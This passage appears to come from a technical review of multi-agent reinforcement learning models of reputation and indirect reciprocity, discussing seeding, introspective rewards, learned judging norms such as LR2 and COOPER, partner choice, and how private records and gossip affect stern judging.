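Smit and Santos tried a weaker version of seeding under stern judging. They gave some of their 50 learners starting values that favoured helping good partners and refusing bad ones, regardless of the partner's group, and then let these agents learn like the rest. At low benefit-to-cost ratios, the outcome depended heavily on how many agents started this way. They conclude that a population in these conditions needs some initially cooperative agents.

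The starting values cannot have lasted long. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update removes a tenth of what remains of the starting value, so less than a tenth is left after 22 updates, and each agent acted as donor about 5,000 times. The starting values must have worked by putting the population in the basin of attraction of cooperation before they faded.

Good starting values are less robust than fixed discriminators. Enough fixed discriminators stop universal defection from being a stable state. It remains stable with good starting values, so a population that later slips into defection has nothing to bring it back to cooperation.

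Starting values that favour helping everyone are even less reliable, because the pseudo-equilibrium Geng and colleagues found lasts only while learners explore too little.

Learners that at first refuse everyone can also come to cooperate without seeding. In Geng and colleagues' public-goods game on networks, agents with fewer connections reached cooperation sooner. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the smaller, and therefore noisier, batches of experience these agents collect between updates.

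Geng and colleagues also let agents learn which whole strategy to use instead of which action to take. The reward for each strategy was its long-run average payoff against the current population, which removed the problem of delayed credit. A population that began with a uniform mix of strategies moved first to unconditional defection, then to tit-for-tat, and then to generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection. It then cycled among generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and the reverse of tit-for-tat, while cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent. These agents played repeated games and had no reputations, so the result is only suggestive for reputation games.

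The reputations that agents start with usually matter less than their starting values, because their effect wears off while strategies stay fixed.

The result is different in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), where reputation scores between −1 and 1 emerge during learning. In a network of ten agents, cooperation reached 73 per cent when all scores started at 0, 56 per cent when they started at −1, 48 per cent when they were random and 38 per cent when they started at 1. The paper conjectures that scores starting at 1 can only fall, and that once they have all fallen slightly, they differ too little to distinguish good agents from bad. This doesn't explain why random scores, most of which could move either way, led to less cooperation than scores that all started at −1. Random scores may reduce cooperation because they indicate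 nonexistent differences between agents.

### Rewarding agents for how they would treat themselves

Anastassacos and colleagues also tried changing the reward to an "introspective" one, a weighted average of what the learner earned in the meeting and what its policy would have earned against a copy of itself. The copy has the learner's label, and the imagined meeting does not affect the learner's real reputation.

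Let w be the weight on the imagined meeting, and suppose the learner meets a partner with the same label as its own, so that its copy would treat it as it treats the partner. Helping then changes the learner's reward by

(1 − w) × (−c) + w × (b − c) = wb − c

This is positive when w is above c/b, which is 0.2 here, even if no other agent pays attention to labels. The effect is the same as if agents met their own kind with probability w, an idea that Anastassacos and colleagues take from evolutionary models.

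The paper defines the weight α inconsistently. In the formula, α multiplies the learner's actual earnings, so a higher α means less introspection, but the text treats α = 1 as the maximum level of introspection. The results fit the text better, because cooperation was close to one half at α = 1, whereas learners that considered only their actual earnings hardly cooperated. The paper also gives the best value of α as 0.8 in one passage and 0.6 in another. Anyone reproducing the experiment will have to try both interpretations of α.

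Introspection alone raised cooperation to at most 75 per cent. Almost 90 per cent of the policies in use were conditional, which makes sense because the copy a learner imagines meeting always has the learner's own label. Imagining it therefore gives a good agent no reason to help bad partners, and stern judging still penalises the agent for helping them.

However, the learners sometimes disagreed on which label to reward, with some helping only good partners and others only bad ones. Introspection cannot resolve this disagreement, because a discriminator in good standing and an antidiscriminator in bad standing both help their own copies and earn the full 4. Without exploration, one antidiscriminator among nine discriminators reduces help to 80 per cent of meetings, and two among eight reduce it to 64 per cent. The disagreement also sometimes allowed unconditional defection to return.

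Fixed discriminators can resolve the disagreement, and far fewer are needed when introspection already gives learners a reason to help. With 5 per cent fixed discriminators and α = 0.6, cooperation reached at least 90 per cent, which is about the maximum possible when learners act at random a tenth of the time. Five per cent of ten agents is less than one agent, so this experiment must have used a larger population, but the paper does not give its size.

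### Putting reputation into the reward

An experimenter can also make learners care about reputation directly. An early example is *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021). Its agents played Clean Up, a video-game-like task in which five players each score a point for every apple they pick. Pollution in a nearby river slows the growth of new apples, so someone has to stop picking and clean the river.

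Each agent also lost reward for cleaning more or less than the group average. The penalty was 2.4 to 3.0 per unit below the average, but only 0.16 to 0.20 per unit above it. This reward makes agents conditional cooperators in the public-goods sense, since they try to keep up with the others. The penalty alone does not start cooperation, because nobody is below average when nobody cleans. But once one agent happens to clean, the agents below the average lose about 15 times as much per unit as the one above it, which tends to push contributions up.

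McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents in groups whose members could identify one another and another 120 in anonymous groups. Agents in identifiable groups cleaned more and earned more. They also took turns at the river more often, instead of each keeping to its own stretch. When 120 people played the game under both conditions, their behaviour differed in the same ways. The model therefore predicted both how much people would cooperate and how they would organise their cooperation. The experimenters built the value of a reputation into the reward, so the study does not show that learners can discover that value for themselves.

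Two models from 2026 apply the same idea to agents on a square grid, where each agent plays with its four neighbours. Both use a mild version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator gets slightly more (T), and all other payoffs are 0. A cooperator who meets a defector therefore does no worse than if it had also defected, whereas in the donation game it would lose c.

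In the first model, by Du, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule*, an agent's reputation runs from 0 to 100 and moves up or down by one point each time it cooperates or defects. Its reward is

(1 − β) × game payoff + β × reputation

with both parts rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Cooperation increased with β at every value of T they tried. At β = 1 only scattered defectors were left, but by then the game no longer affected the reward at all. A better test is their run with β = 0.3 and T = 1.05, in which cooperators took over most of the grid. Even so, defecting against a cooperator paid only 5 per cent more than cooperating, compared with 25 per cent more in the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1.

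The effect of reputation disappeared when the learning rate was close to zero, because the agents learned almost nothing. It also disappeared when the discount factor was close to 1. Du and colleagues argue that distant rewards then obscure the immediate advantage of a good reputation. Another possible reason is that at a discount factor of exactly 1, which they also tested, Q-learning adds up future rewards without limit, so its estimates keep growing.

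In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), reputation also controls how much an agent explores. Agents explore more when their reputation is lower than their neighbours' and less when it is higher. With a baseline exploration rate of 2 per cent and the strongest setting, an agent with a reputation of 0 among neighbours with 100 acts at random 39 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent in the reverse case. Agents with poor reputations therefore often try cooperating, while those with good reputations rarely damage them by accident.

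This rule raised cooperation, and reversing it lowered cooperation. Cooperation rose further when agents with low reputations gained extra points for cooperating and those with high reputations lost extra points for defecting. The effects had the same direction when reputation affected only exploration, not reward. But an agent that explores 39 per cent of the time cooperates by chance in about a fifth of its moves, whatever it has learned, so some of the extra cooperation may be random rather than learned.

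When reputation did enter the reward, the outcome depended on its weight, θ. Li and colleagues calculate that cooperating gives the higher immediate reward if the number of cooperating neighbours is below

θ/(1 − θ) × 4T(δ + 1) / [100(T − 1)]

where δ is the size of the larger reputation changes. With T = 1.5 and δ = 3, the limit is 0.72 neighbours at θ = 0.6 and 4.32 at θ = 0.9. At the higher weight, cooperating is therefore always better, and nearly everyone cooperated. At the lower weight, it is better only for an agent whose neighbours all defect, and the grid settled into a checkerboard of cooperators with high reputations and defectors with low ones.

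Li and colleagues put cooperation in this state at about 60 per cent, but their neighbour counts suggest a lower figure. About 97 per cent of cooperators' neighbours were defectors and about 95 per cent of defectors' neighbours were cooperators, which is possible only if roughly half the agents cooperate.

In the checkerboard, cooperators give to neighbours with bad reputations and defectors exploit neighbours with good ones, which is almost the opposite of discrimination. Agents in both models see only their own last action, so they cannot treat good and bad neighbours differently, and any lasting cooperation is unconditional. It survives because agents receive reward directly for their reputation, and it would presumably end if the designer removed that reward.

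These experiments may also have been too short to detect slow recoveries. In Zhao and colleagues' grid model, some populations near the critical temptation fell into almost complete defection and recovered only after about 100,000 steps. Both Du and colleagues and Li and colleagues ended their simulations at 100,000 steps.

### Choosing partners instead of refusing them

The agents described so far have to play with whomever they meet. If they could choose their partners, they might avoid those with bad records and no longer need to refuse help. Earlier models of partner choice assumed that everyone could see each candidate's last action. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption.

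In their model, each of 30 Q-learners chooses a partner in every round, and the chosen agent cannot decline. The two then play a prisoner's dilemma that is equivalent to a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus a fixed payment of 1 to each player. One randomly chosen observer watches each game. Each agent remembers only the last action it saw each other agent take, whether it was playing against that agent or observing.

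Without observers, fewer than 20 per cent of games ended in mutual cooperation when only the player who had chosen the other learned from the game whether to do so again. This rose to just over 40 per cent when both players learned whether to choose each other again. Adding one observer per game raised mutual cooperation above 90 per cent after about 17,000 episodes. In a population of 50, it fell to about 85 per cent, and adding a second observer brought it back above 90 per cent.

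Even with partner choice, most agents ended up playing tit-for-tat, which here means cooperating with partners last seen cooperating and defecting against the rest. Unconditional cooperators were the second most common type, and defectors learned to choose them as partners and exploit them. Because a cooperator cannot stop a defector from choosing it, defection stays profitable unless enough agents refuse to cooperate with known defectors.

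When Leung and colleagues raised the exploration rate from 0.01 to 0.05, more agents became unconditional cooperators and the population became less resistant to defectors. Mutual cooperation stayed below 80 per cent, and random moves would directly account for only about five percentage points of the loss.

Tit-for-tat agents judge others by their last action alone, as under image scoring, so an agent that refuses to cooperate with a defector risks looking like a defector. Partner choice probably reduces this problem, because an agent that picks cooperators has to refuse only when a defector picks it, and only the defector and one observer see the refusal.

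Exclusion might contribute more to cooperation if agents could also decline to play, which Leung and colleagues did not test. Some evidence for this comes from the experiment with people in which undercover bots failed to increase cooperation. *A new sociology of humans and machines* reports that a single bot, openly identified as one, succeeded by suggesting that participants connect with cooperators and exclude defectors.

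## Learning to judge as well as to act

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the norm and the agents learned only how to respond to it. Without a given norm, agents have to learn how to label others while still learning how to treat them.

### Why judging is harder to learn

A donor who helps gives up c now and, if reputations work, receives a gift later. Judging has no immediate effect on the judge's payoff. The verdict changes another agent's label, which affects the judge later only if third parties act on the label, the labelled agent changes its behaviour as a result, and that agent then meets the judge.

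Lin and colleagues call the general difficulty the influence attribution problem. A learner that changes how it gives affects the population only through its own record, whereas changing how it judges alters the records of all the agents it judges but never its own. Their learner worked out whom to praise when the same agents could meet again, because praise made a cooperative opponent more generous to the learner. When each donor met each recipient only once, the learning signal for judging fell to a fifth, and the learner gave everyone the same verdict.

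There is also a circularity. Let d be the extra chance of a good label that an agent gets by helping a good partner instead of refusing. Under a fixed norm, d is close to 1. If agents have to learn to judge, their first verdicts are random and d is close to 0. Helping a good partner is then worthwhile only if

γ × d × g × b > c

where g is, as before, the extra chance of help that a good label brings. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the product of d and g must exceed 0.2. If verdicts are random, nobody has a reason to act on labels, so g stays at zero. If nobody acts on labels, verdicts have no consequences, so judges have no reason to make them informative.

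### The experiment without a central judge

Anastassacos and colleagues replaced the central judge in their experiment with a randomly chosen third agent, which labeled both players after each encounter. This agent saw what each player did and the label of that player's partner, so it could learn any of the 16 norms. It received no reward for judging. The benefit-to-cost ratio was 5.

| Help given to the learners | Norm fixed in advance | Norm learned |
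|---|---|---|
| None | almost no cooperation | no cooperation |
| Fixed discriminators only | sharp rise at 20% of agents | 30% cooperation with 50% of agents |
| Fixed discriminators and introspective reward | at least 90% cooperation with 5% of agents | 80% cooperation with 50% of agents |

The introspective reward worked better alone than fixed discriminators did, but it again left the learners without a shared meaning for the labels.

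The condition on d and g may explain why half the population was barely enough. Suppose the fixed agents judge by an effective norm and the learners' verdicts are random at first. Both d and g then start near k, the share of fixed agents. Helping is worthwhile only if k² exceeds 0.2, so k must be above about 45 per cent. Under a fixed norm, k had to exceed only 20 per cent. This explanation is uncertain because Anastassacos and colleagues do not say how the fixed agents judged.

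### Why the learners settled on image scoring

With both aids in place, the agents coordinated on image scoring 75 per cent of the time, although stern judging was equally available. Anastassacos and colleagues point out that an image-scoring verdict depends only on the agent's own action, which is enough to represent its behaviour.

Image scoring also has an advantage early in learning, when labels are still close to random. A stern judge then approves about half the time, whether the agent it is judging helps everyone or no one. An image-scoring judge always approves of an agent that helps everyone and never of one that helps no one, so its labels predict behaviour from the start. Stern judging separates helpers from defectors only after the labels it relies on have become meaningful.

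Anastassacos and colleagues describe image scoring combined with discrimination as a stable equilibrium. That conflicts with the known weakness of image scoring, under which learners drift from discriminating to helping everyone and then to defecting. The stability in this experiment came from the fixed discriminators, which made up half the agents and could not drift, rather than from the norm itself. Even if every learner had become an unconditional cooperator, the fixed discriminators would have kept a good label worth about 2.5 units per meeting, well above the cost of 1.

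The reported 80 per cent cooperation is hard to get from image scoring. Suppose everyone discriminates, all judges use image scoring and the learners act at random a tenth of the time. Random refusals then turn good labels bad at the same rate as random help turns bad labels good, so half the labels are good and only about half of all acts are help.

The other quarter of the verdicts may have raised cooperation. If those verdicts approved of refusing a bad partner, as simple standing and stern judging do, cooperation would rise to almost 90 per cent. A minority of judges who excuse justified refusals could thus restore most of the cooperation lost under image scoring. Alternatively, some learners may have helped bad partners as well as good ones. The published results don't show which explanation is correct.

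### LR2: verdicts that scale the reward

*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), a method that gives every agent one neural network for choosing whether to cooperate and another for judging its neighbours. It uses no fixed discriminators. In the main experiments, 400 agents on a square grid each played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. Two cooperators got 1 each, two defectors got 0 each, and when a defector met a cooperator, the defector got T and the cooperator got a negative payoff S.

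An agent's reputation P, between 0 and 1, is a running average of its neighbours' verdicts. It enters the agent's reward as follows:

reward = β × payoff + (1 − β) × P × payoff

With β = 0.6, an agent with a perfect reputation keeps its whole payoff and one with a reputation of 0 keeps 60 per cent of it. Among cooperating neighbours, a cooperator therefore gets β + (1 − β)P per game and a defector with no reputation gets βT. Cooperating is better if

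T < 1 + P(1 − β)/β

At the highest temptation for which Ren and colleagues report reputations, T = 1.37, cooperators had an average reputation of about 0.75. That puts the limit on T at 1.75 for β = 0.5, 1.5 for β = 0.6 and 1.32 for β = 0.7. The simulations broadly follow this pattern. At T = 1.30, cooperation was 98, 82 and 15 per cent respectively, and at T = 1.35 it was 98, 33 and 0 per cent. At β = 0.6, cooperation fell before T reached the limit, presumably because cooperators in the simulations also have defecting neighbours.

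LR2 trains the judging network by letting the neighbours update their behaviour in response to the verdicts and then having everyone play again. The judge compares its payoff from each neighbour with its average payoff from all of them, and loses reward for disagreeing with other agents who judge the same neighbour. The paper's formula adds up the payoff comparisons over all neighbours, which always gives zero, so a working version must presumably treat each neighbour separately. To update, the judge must also know how its verdict changed a neighbour's policy, which strangers would rarely know.

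Cooperation was highest when agreement had a small weight (0.2). At T = 1.37, it was lowest when agreement counted as much as payoff.

The agents learned to give defectors reputations below 0.1 and cooperators much higher ones. Cooperation declined at first because the agents had not yet learned to judge, then spread from surviving clusters of cooperators. In a dilemma with T = 1.3 and S = −0.3, LR2 reached 98 per cent cooperation. When agents could see the learned reputations but these did not affect their rewards, there was no cooperation. In a milder dilemma, with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1, seeing the reputations was enough for 95 per cent cooperation, whereas agents who saw only their neighbours' past actions never cooperated. This is the best evidence from LR2 that learned reputations can be useful purely as information.

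Ren and colleagues also compared LR2 with fixed norms:

| Judging rule | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (LR2) | 82% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
| Image scoring | 80% | 53% | 28% | 11% |
| Simple standing | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Stern judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shunning | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

They conclude that LR2 consistently outperforms the fixed norms, but simple standing does better at the two highest temptations. LR2's results are within five percentage points of image scoring's throughout, which suggests that the agents learned something close to that norm.

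Stern judging probably fails because each agent on the grid chooses one action for all four neighbours at once. If some neighbours have good reputations and others bad ones, no action can satisfy a stern judge. For the same reason, LR2 agents cannot refuse to help one defector while helping everyone else. Their verdicts discourage defection mainly by lowering the defector's reward, which works only on agents whose rewards include reputation. When Ren and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the agents with selfish ones that ignored reputation, cooperation at T = 1.30 fell from 82 to 35 per cent. With 30 per cent selfish agents, it disappeared.

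The number of partners mattered just as much. With eight neighbours instead of four, cooperation was at most 1 per cent. In populations without a grid, agents almost always cooperated when they met one or four partners per round and never when they met eight.

### Does LR2 punish reputable agents?

*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* criticizes LR2's formula for scaling losses as well as gains. An agent that cooperates with a defector receives −c, and the formula counts all of this loss if the agent's reputation is high but only part of it if its reputation is low. Early in learning, when one-sided cooperation is common, the agents with the best reputations therefore have the strongest incentive to stop cooperating.

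The formula does have this effect, but the comparison in that paper makes it larger than in the original method. The comparison uses reputations from −1 to 1 with β = 0.5, so the worst reputation reduces an agent's gains and losses to zero. With Ren and colleagues' range of 0 to 1, the worst reputation halves them. A good reputation also increases the reward from mutual cooperation, which is why LR2 can work once cooperators have formed clusters.

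The objection is most serious in the one-sided donation game, where a donor's payoff from helping is always negative, so a better reputation makes each act of help feel like a larger loss. Lin and colleagues tested LR2 in such a game against fixed opponents, and LR2 settled on a constant response in every task that called for a conditional one.

### COOPER: learning judgments for one's own use

The same paper that criticises LR2 proposes a method called COOPER (Cooperation with Emergent Reputation), which adds no reputation term to the reward. Each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every agent, including itself, and shares its scores with its neighbours in a fixed social network. Three modules work in sequence:

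1. The gossip module combines the agent's own scores with those of its neighbours.
2. The policy module decides whether to cooperate, given the partner's score and an estimate of the agent's own reputation.
3. The interaction module revises the partner's score, using what both players did in their last two meetings.

During training, the order changes so that the interaction module revises the score before the policy module uses it. The reward from the game therefore adjusts all three modules together. Because an agent's judgments are inputs to its own decisions, it learns to make judgments that increase its reward. This avoids much of the difficulty of learning to judge, because a judgment no longer has to influence other agents before it affects the agent that made it.

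A drawback of changing the order is that the revised score already reflects the action that the training step is supposed to evaluate, so the policy module can partly infer that action from the score. The experiments don't compare this order with the ordinary one, so they don't show how much the change contributes.

### COOPER among fixed co-players

A single COOPER agent first joined nine agents with fixed rules. These agents raised a partner's score by 0.25 when the partner cooperated, lowered it by 0.25 when the partner defected, and passed the changes on to their neighbours. COOPER learned to cooperate when it played against reputation-sensitive tit-for-tat players, who copied a partner's last move but defected against anyone with a low score.

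Another group consisted of agents labelled ALLD-RA, which refuse by default but help anyone whose score exceeds 0.5. Despite the name, they are strict discriminators. Since all scores start at 0, they never help one another unless some other agent helps first. COOPER did this, helping until its score passed the threshold and then receiving help in return. When it occupied a well-connected position, the favourable scores it gave the others spread through gossip, and they began to help one another too. One learner thus did what fixed discriminators had done in earlier experiments.

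The most informative test mixed two unconditional cooperators, two ALLD-RA agents and five tit-for-tat players. COOPER cooperated at a high rate with the conditional players and slightly less with the unconditional cooperators, who helped it whatever it did. It did not exploit the unconditional cooperators fully, because they still recorded its refusals and reported them to agents who would react.

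The rules left some room for exploitation. An agent with the maximum score of 1 can lose 0.25 and remain above both thresholds, 0.5 and 0.25. A refusal that other agents hear of only through gossip lowers the score even less, because they average the change over all their neighbours. Unconditional cooperators were therefore safe only to the extent that the conditional cooperators around them reacted to how others treated them.

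### COOPER playing against itself

When all ten agents used COOPER, they reached 73 per cent cooperation in a network with a few highly connected hubs. This is a substantial result because the benefit was only 1.67 times the cost (0.5 against 0.3), and agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, ended up defecting. Cooperation was lower in networks where connections were spread more evenly, and lowest when every agent was connected to every other.

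Both judging modules contributed to cooperation. Cooperation never emerged without the interaction module, because gossip alone had no connection to what anyone had done. It was also lower when agents had no gossip module.

Cooperation also fell with population size, to 40 per cent among 30 agents and 34 per cent among 60. The paper suggests that gossip needs more steps to cross a larger network, but all populations trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones may have needed more training. When agents could distort the scores they shared, cooperation among ten agents fell from 73 to 47 per cent.

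### A norm of taking turns

The norm that COOPER agents learned in the fully connected network resembles none of the standard ones. An agent lowers its partner's score by about 1 after helping and raises it by about 1 after refusing. It helps partners whose score is above −0.3 and refuses those below −0.6. Between these thresholds, the probability of help rises steadily with the score.

Suppose A and B start with scores of 0. Both help and earn 0.2 each, and both scores fall to −1. At the next meeting both refuse and earn nothing, and the scores return to 0. The pair therefore alternates between mutual help and mutual refusal, and earns half of what it would from constant cooperation.

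The paper calls this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. To show this, it lets B refuse once, at the first meeting. B gets 0.5 and A loses 0.3. A then refuses and B helps, so B loses 0.3 and the scores return to 0. B's total is 0.2, the same as before. But a permanent defector does much better:

| B's behaviour | B's payoff, meeting 1 | B's payoff, meeting 2 | B's total | A's total |
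|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Refuses once, then follows the rule | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always refuses | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

By the stated rule, A's score for B depends only on what A has done. A helps, refuses and helps again regardless of what B does, so B can earn two and a half times as much by refusing every time as by following the rule. The rule is therefore not an equilibrium. Even a single refusal slightly raises B's payoff if B discounts the future. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, B earns 0.203 instead of 0.2.

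This two-player summary simplifies the trained agents, which also consider gossip and their own reputation, and help more when that reputation is high. A permanent defector might therefore do worse against them, but the experiments never tested one in a population that had learned this norm.

COOPER agents cooperate conditionally, in that they treat a partner differently according to its score. In the simplified rule, however, the score depends on whether the agent has just helped that partner, not on how the partner has treated others. Gossip may extend this effect somewhat, since a neighbour that has just helped a partner also lowers its score for that partner and shares the new score, making agents that hear it less likely to help the same partner. On this reading, agents pass over partners who have recently received help, which spreads help around but does not deter defection.

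Position in the network also affected the norm. Hubs took turns in much the same way. Agents with few connections helped only some of the time after mutual cooperation, but always helped otherwise, even when their partner had just exploited them. This makes the overall cooperation rate higher than simple alternation would, but gives a defector even more to gain.

COOPER therefore shows that learners can develop shared scoring rules and cooperate without a reputation bonus, but not yet that they can develop a norm that protects cooperators. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026), the most recent work to build on LR2 and COOPER, returns to a fixed rule for judging and studies how the resulting opinions spread.

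### Letting one learner choose the norm

Another approach is to separate judging from playing and reward the judge directly. In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026), a central learner chooses one of the 16 norms for a population of 100 imitators, each of which is an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector or a discriminator. The learner's reward is the population's cooperation rate, so it benefits immediately from judging well, unlike the players in the other experiments.

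The learner does not know which strategies the agents use. Before each choice, it sees L interactions, each consisting of a donor's action and the recipient's label. One agent may then change its strategy, and the learner chooses again. The benefit-to-cost ratio is 10 and both error rates are 1 per cent.

With one observation (L = 1), the learner did about as well as picking a norm at random each time. With more observations, up to 1,000, it generally achieved more cooperation, from a wider range of starting populations, and adapted its choice of norm more closely to the mix of strategies. The improvement was not always steady. Pires and colleagues suggest that better information also makes the task harder, because the learner must then tell apart similar populations that need different norms.

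Training was also difficult because populations often stayed close to universal defection for long periods, and a learner that saw little else forgot what it had learned about other situations. Training on several populations at once helped.

Even with 1,000 observations, the learner achieved less cooperation than a fixed norm of either stern judging or image scoring. Pires and colleagues present this as work in progress, and the result supports fixed norms only in a population whose benefit-to-cost ratio and error rates never change. A learner might be more useful when these change.

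Part of the gap may come from how the model generates observations. To distinguish discriminators from a mixture of unconditional cooperators and defectors, an observer has to see whether donors treat good and bad recipients differently. In the published formula, the probability of seeing a good recipient helped is the overall rate of help multiplied by the share of good recipients, and the formula for bad recipients has the same form. This treats help as independent of the recipient's label, even if every donor is a discriminator. If the simulations use this formula, more observations improve the learner's estimates of how often agents help and how many are in good standing, but provide no direct evidence of whether their help is conditional.

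One group of populations ended in defection regardless of how much the learner saw. These populations consisted mainly of unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, who ignore labels, so no choice of norm could prevent this outcome.

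## When observers disagree about who is good

Most results on stern judging and simple standing assume that all agents agree on each agent's reputation. If each observer keeps a private record, two agents can follow the same norm and still judge each other to be bad. Discriminators under stern judging then lose to unconditional defectors.

### One mistake among three observers

Suppose A, B and C use stern judging, watch every meeting and start by regarding everyone as good. X helps Y, but C mistakes the help for a refusal. Nobody makes another mistake.

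| Meeting | A and B's verdict on the donor | C's verdict on the donor |
|---|---|---|
| X helps Y | X is good | X is bad (the mistake) |
| C refuses X | C is bad | C is good |
| B helps X | B is good | B is bad |
| A refuses C | A is good | A is bad |

In the second meeting, C refuses to help X, as the norm requires, because C regards X as bad. A and B regard X as good, so to them C has refused someone who deserved help. By the end, C regards X, A and B as bad, and A and B regard C as bad.

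How easily a disagreement spreads depends on the norm. If two observers disagree about a recipient, then under stern judging they also disagree about the donor, whether it helps or refuses. Under simple standing, they both approve if the donor helps and disagree only if it refuses. Under image scoring, the verdict on the donor does not depend on the recipient's reputation, so a disagreement about one agent never spreads to another.

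### Stern judging without a shared record

Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, calculated where opinions settle in a large population of discriminators. Unless everyone observes every meeting without error, exactly half the others eventually consider any given agent good. Smaller error rates only delay this outcome.

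Uchida and Sasaki attribute the collapse to the lack of any way to resolve a disagreement. They write that two observers who disagree about an agent will go on disagreeing whatever it does. This is too strong, because the observers agree again once the agent has met a recipient about whom they agree. Until then, however, they also come to disagree about any agent who meets the disputed one. On average, each disagreement leads to one new disagreement before it is resolved, and errors add more.

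Let D be the share of agents about whom two observers disagree, and let m be the chance that exactly one of them misjudges a given act. If both watch every meeting, then after each agent has acted once

new D = D(1 − m) + (1 − D)m

For any error rate m above zero, the disagreement D between observers settles at 50 per cent. If each observer errs 1 per cent of the time, D reaches about 43 per cent after each agent has acted 50 times. Uchida and Sasaki simulated 100 agents with this error rate, 99 per cent of whom watched each meeting. After 5,000 meetings, or 50 acts per agent, the records were completely disordered.

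An agent has no reason to help if its reputation is good half the time whatever it does. With b = 5, c = 1 and no failed donations, discriminators earn 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2. A rare unconditional cooperator earns 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5, and a rare defector earns 2.5. Defectors therefore replace the discriminators, and cooperation falls to zero. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*.

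Missing information does less harm than disagreement if verdicts remain public, because the next verdict can correct everyone's record at once. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) studies limited information with public verdicts, so its results do not cover private records.

### The leading eight with private records

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all of the leading eight. In their simulations, 50 players each saw 90 per cent of other players' meetings and misread 5 per cent of what they saw, with b = 5 and c = 1. Under each norm, its conditional cooperators competed with ALLC and ALLD, and players tended to copy those who earned more. The table gives the share of time that each strategy was in use for the six named norms:

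| Norm | Conditional cooperators | ALLC | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89.1% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
| Judging | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Standing | 30.0% | 4.3% | 65.8% |
| Staying | 24.4% | 5.5% | 70.1% |
| Simple standing | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| Stern judging | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Under the other two norms, ALLD also had more than 99 per cent. The figure for Judging is misleading, because its players came to regard everyone as bad and so never helped.

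Simple standing fails partly because players who use it judge too many defectors to be good. In a population divided equally among the three strategies, they regarded 31 per cent of defectors as good, since a defector gains a good reputation by refusing to help another bad agent. Once defectors had taken over, a single conditional cooperator's strategy had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of replacing theirs, compared with 1 in 50 for a neutral strategy.

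Under standing and Staying, populations went through the familiar cycle that starts with unconditional cooperators, and spent most of their time in defection.

Consistent standing does better because it requires two bad agents to help each other when they meet, whereas stern judging requires them to refuse. Even so, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65 per cent. When the whole population followed consistent standing, agents cooperated less than 70 per cent of the time once the error rate passed 5 per cent, even if everyone saw every meeting. Such a population always recovers from a single disagreement, but often so slowly that new errors occur first. Raising the benefit-to-cost ratio does not solve this, because it allows unconditional cooperators to invade.

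### Gossip

Agents can reduce disagreement by comparing opinions. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) calculates how much gossip they need to do so. In the model, each agent first judges every other agent by one randomly chosen act. Then, in each round of gossip, each agent adopts a randomly chosen peer's opinion of every other agent, picking a new peer for each opinion. After T rounds among N agents, disagreement has fallen to e^(−τ) times its initial level, where τ = T/N.

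Without gossip, universal defection is the only stable state under stern judging. Discriminators become stable if b/c exceeds R* = 1/[(1 − 2δ)(1 − e)], the threshold for public reputations, and τ exceeds

ln { [2 − R/(R − 1/(2(1 − δ)))] × R/(R − R*) }

where R is b/c. With R = 5 and both error rates at 2 per cent, the minimum is about 0.12, or 12 rounds among 100 agents.

Agents could instead consult one shared source with some probability and otherwise keep their own opinions. Kawakatsu and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent. Solving their equations for this example gives:

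| Rounds of gossip among 100 agents | Equivalent chance of consulting one source | Discriminators in good standing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 12 (minimum for stability) | 33% | 56% |
| 40 | 57% | 70% |
| 100 | 80% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 96% |

The minimum amount of gossip protects discriminators from defectors but barely raises cooperation. Gossip also requires a lot of communication. With twelve rounds, an agent collects twelve second-hand opinions of a donor for every act it sees that donor perform. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to the population, so 10,000 agents would need about 1,200. Using a single source avoids this growth but makes every agent depend on that source.

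Random distortion makes more gossip necessary. A bias towards favourable reports helps under all three norms that Kawakatsu and colleagues tested (stern judging, simple standing and shunning). When distortion is common, a strong bias towards unfavourable reports can also help under stern judging, because observers who agree that an agent is bad will accept a refusal to help it. Under simple standing and shunning, this bias makes defectors harder to keep out. However, all agents in the model share the same bias, and none lies for its own advantage. The paper cites earlier work in which dishonest gossipers sometimes did better than honest ones.

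Observers could also reduce disagreement without communicating, by judging a donor according to the donor's own opinion of the recipient. The same equations apply, and in this example observers would need to take the donor's view in about 11 per cent of their judgments. But they would have to know what the donor believed.

### A public judge

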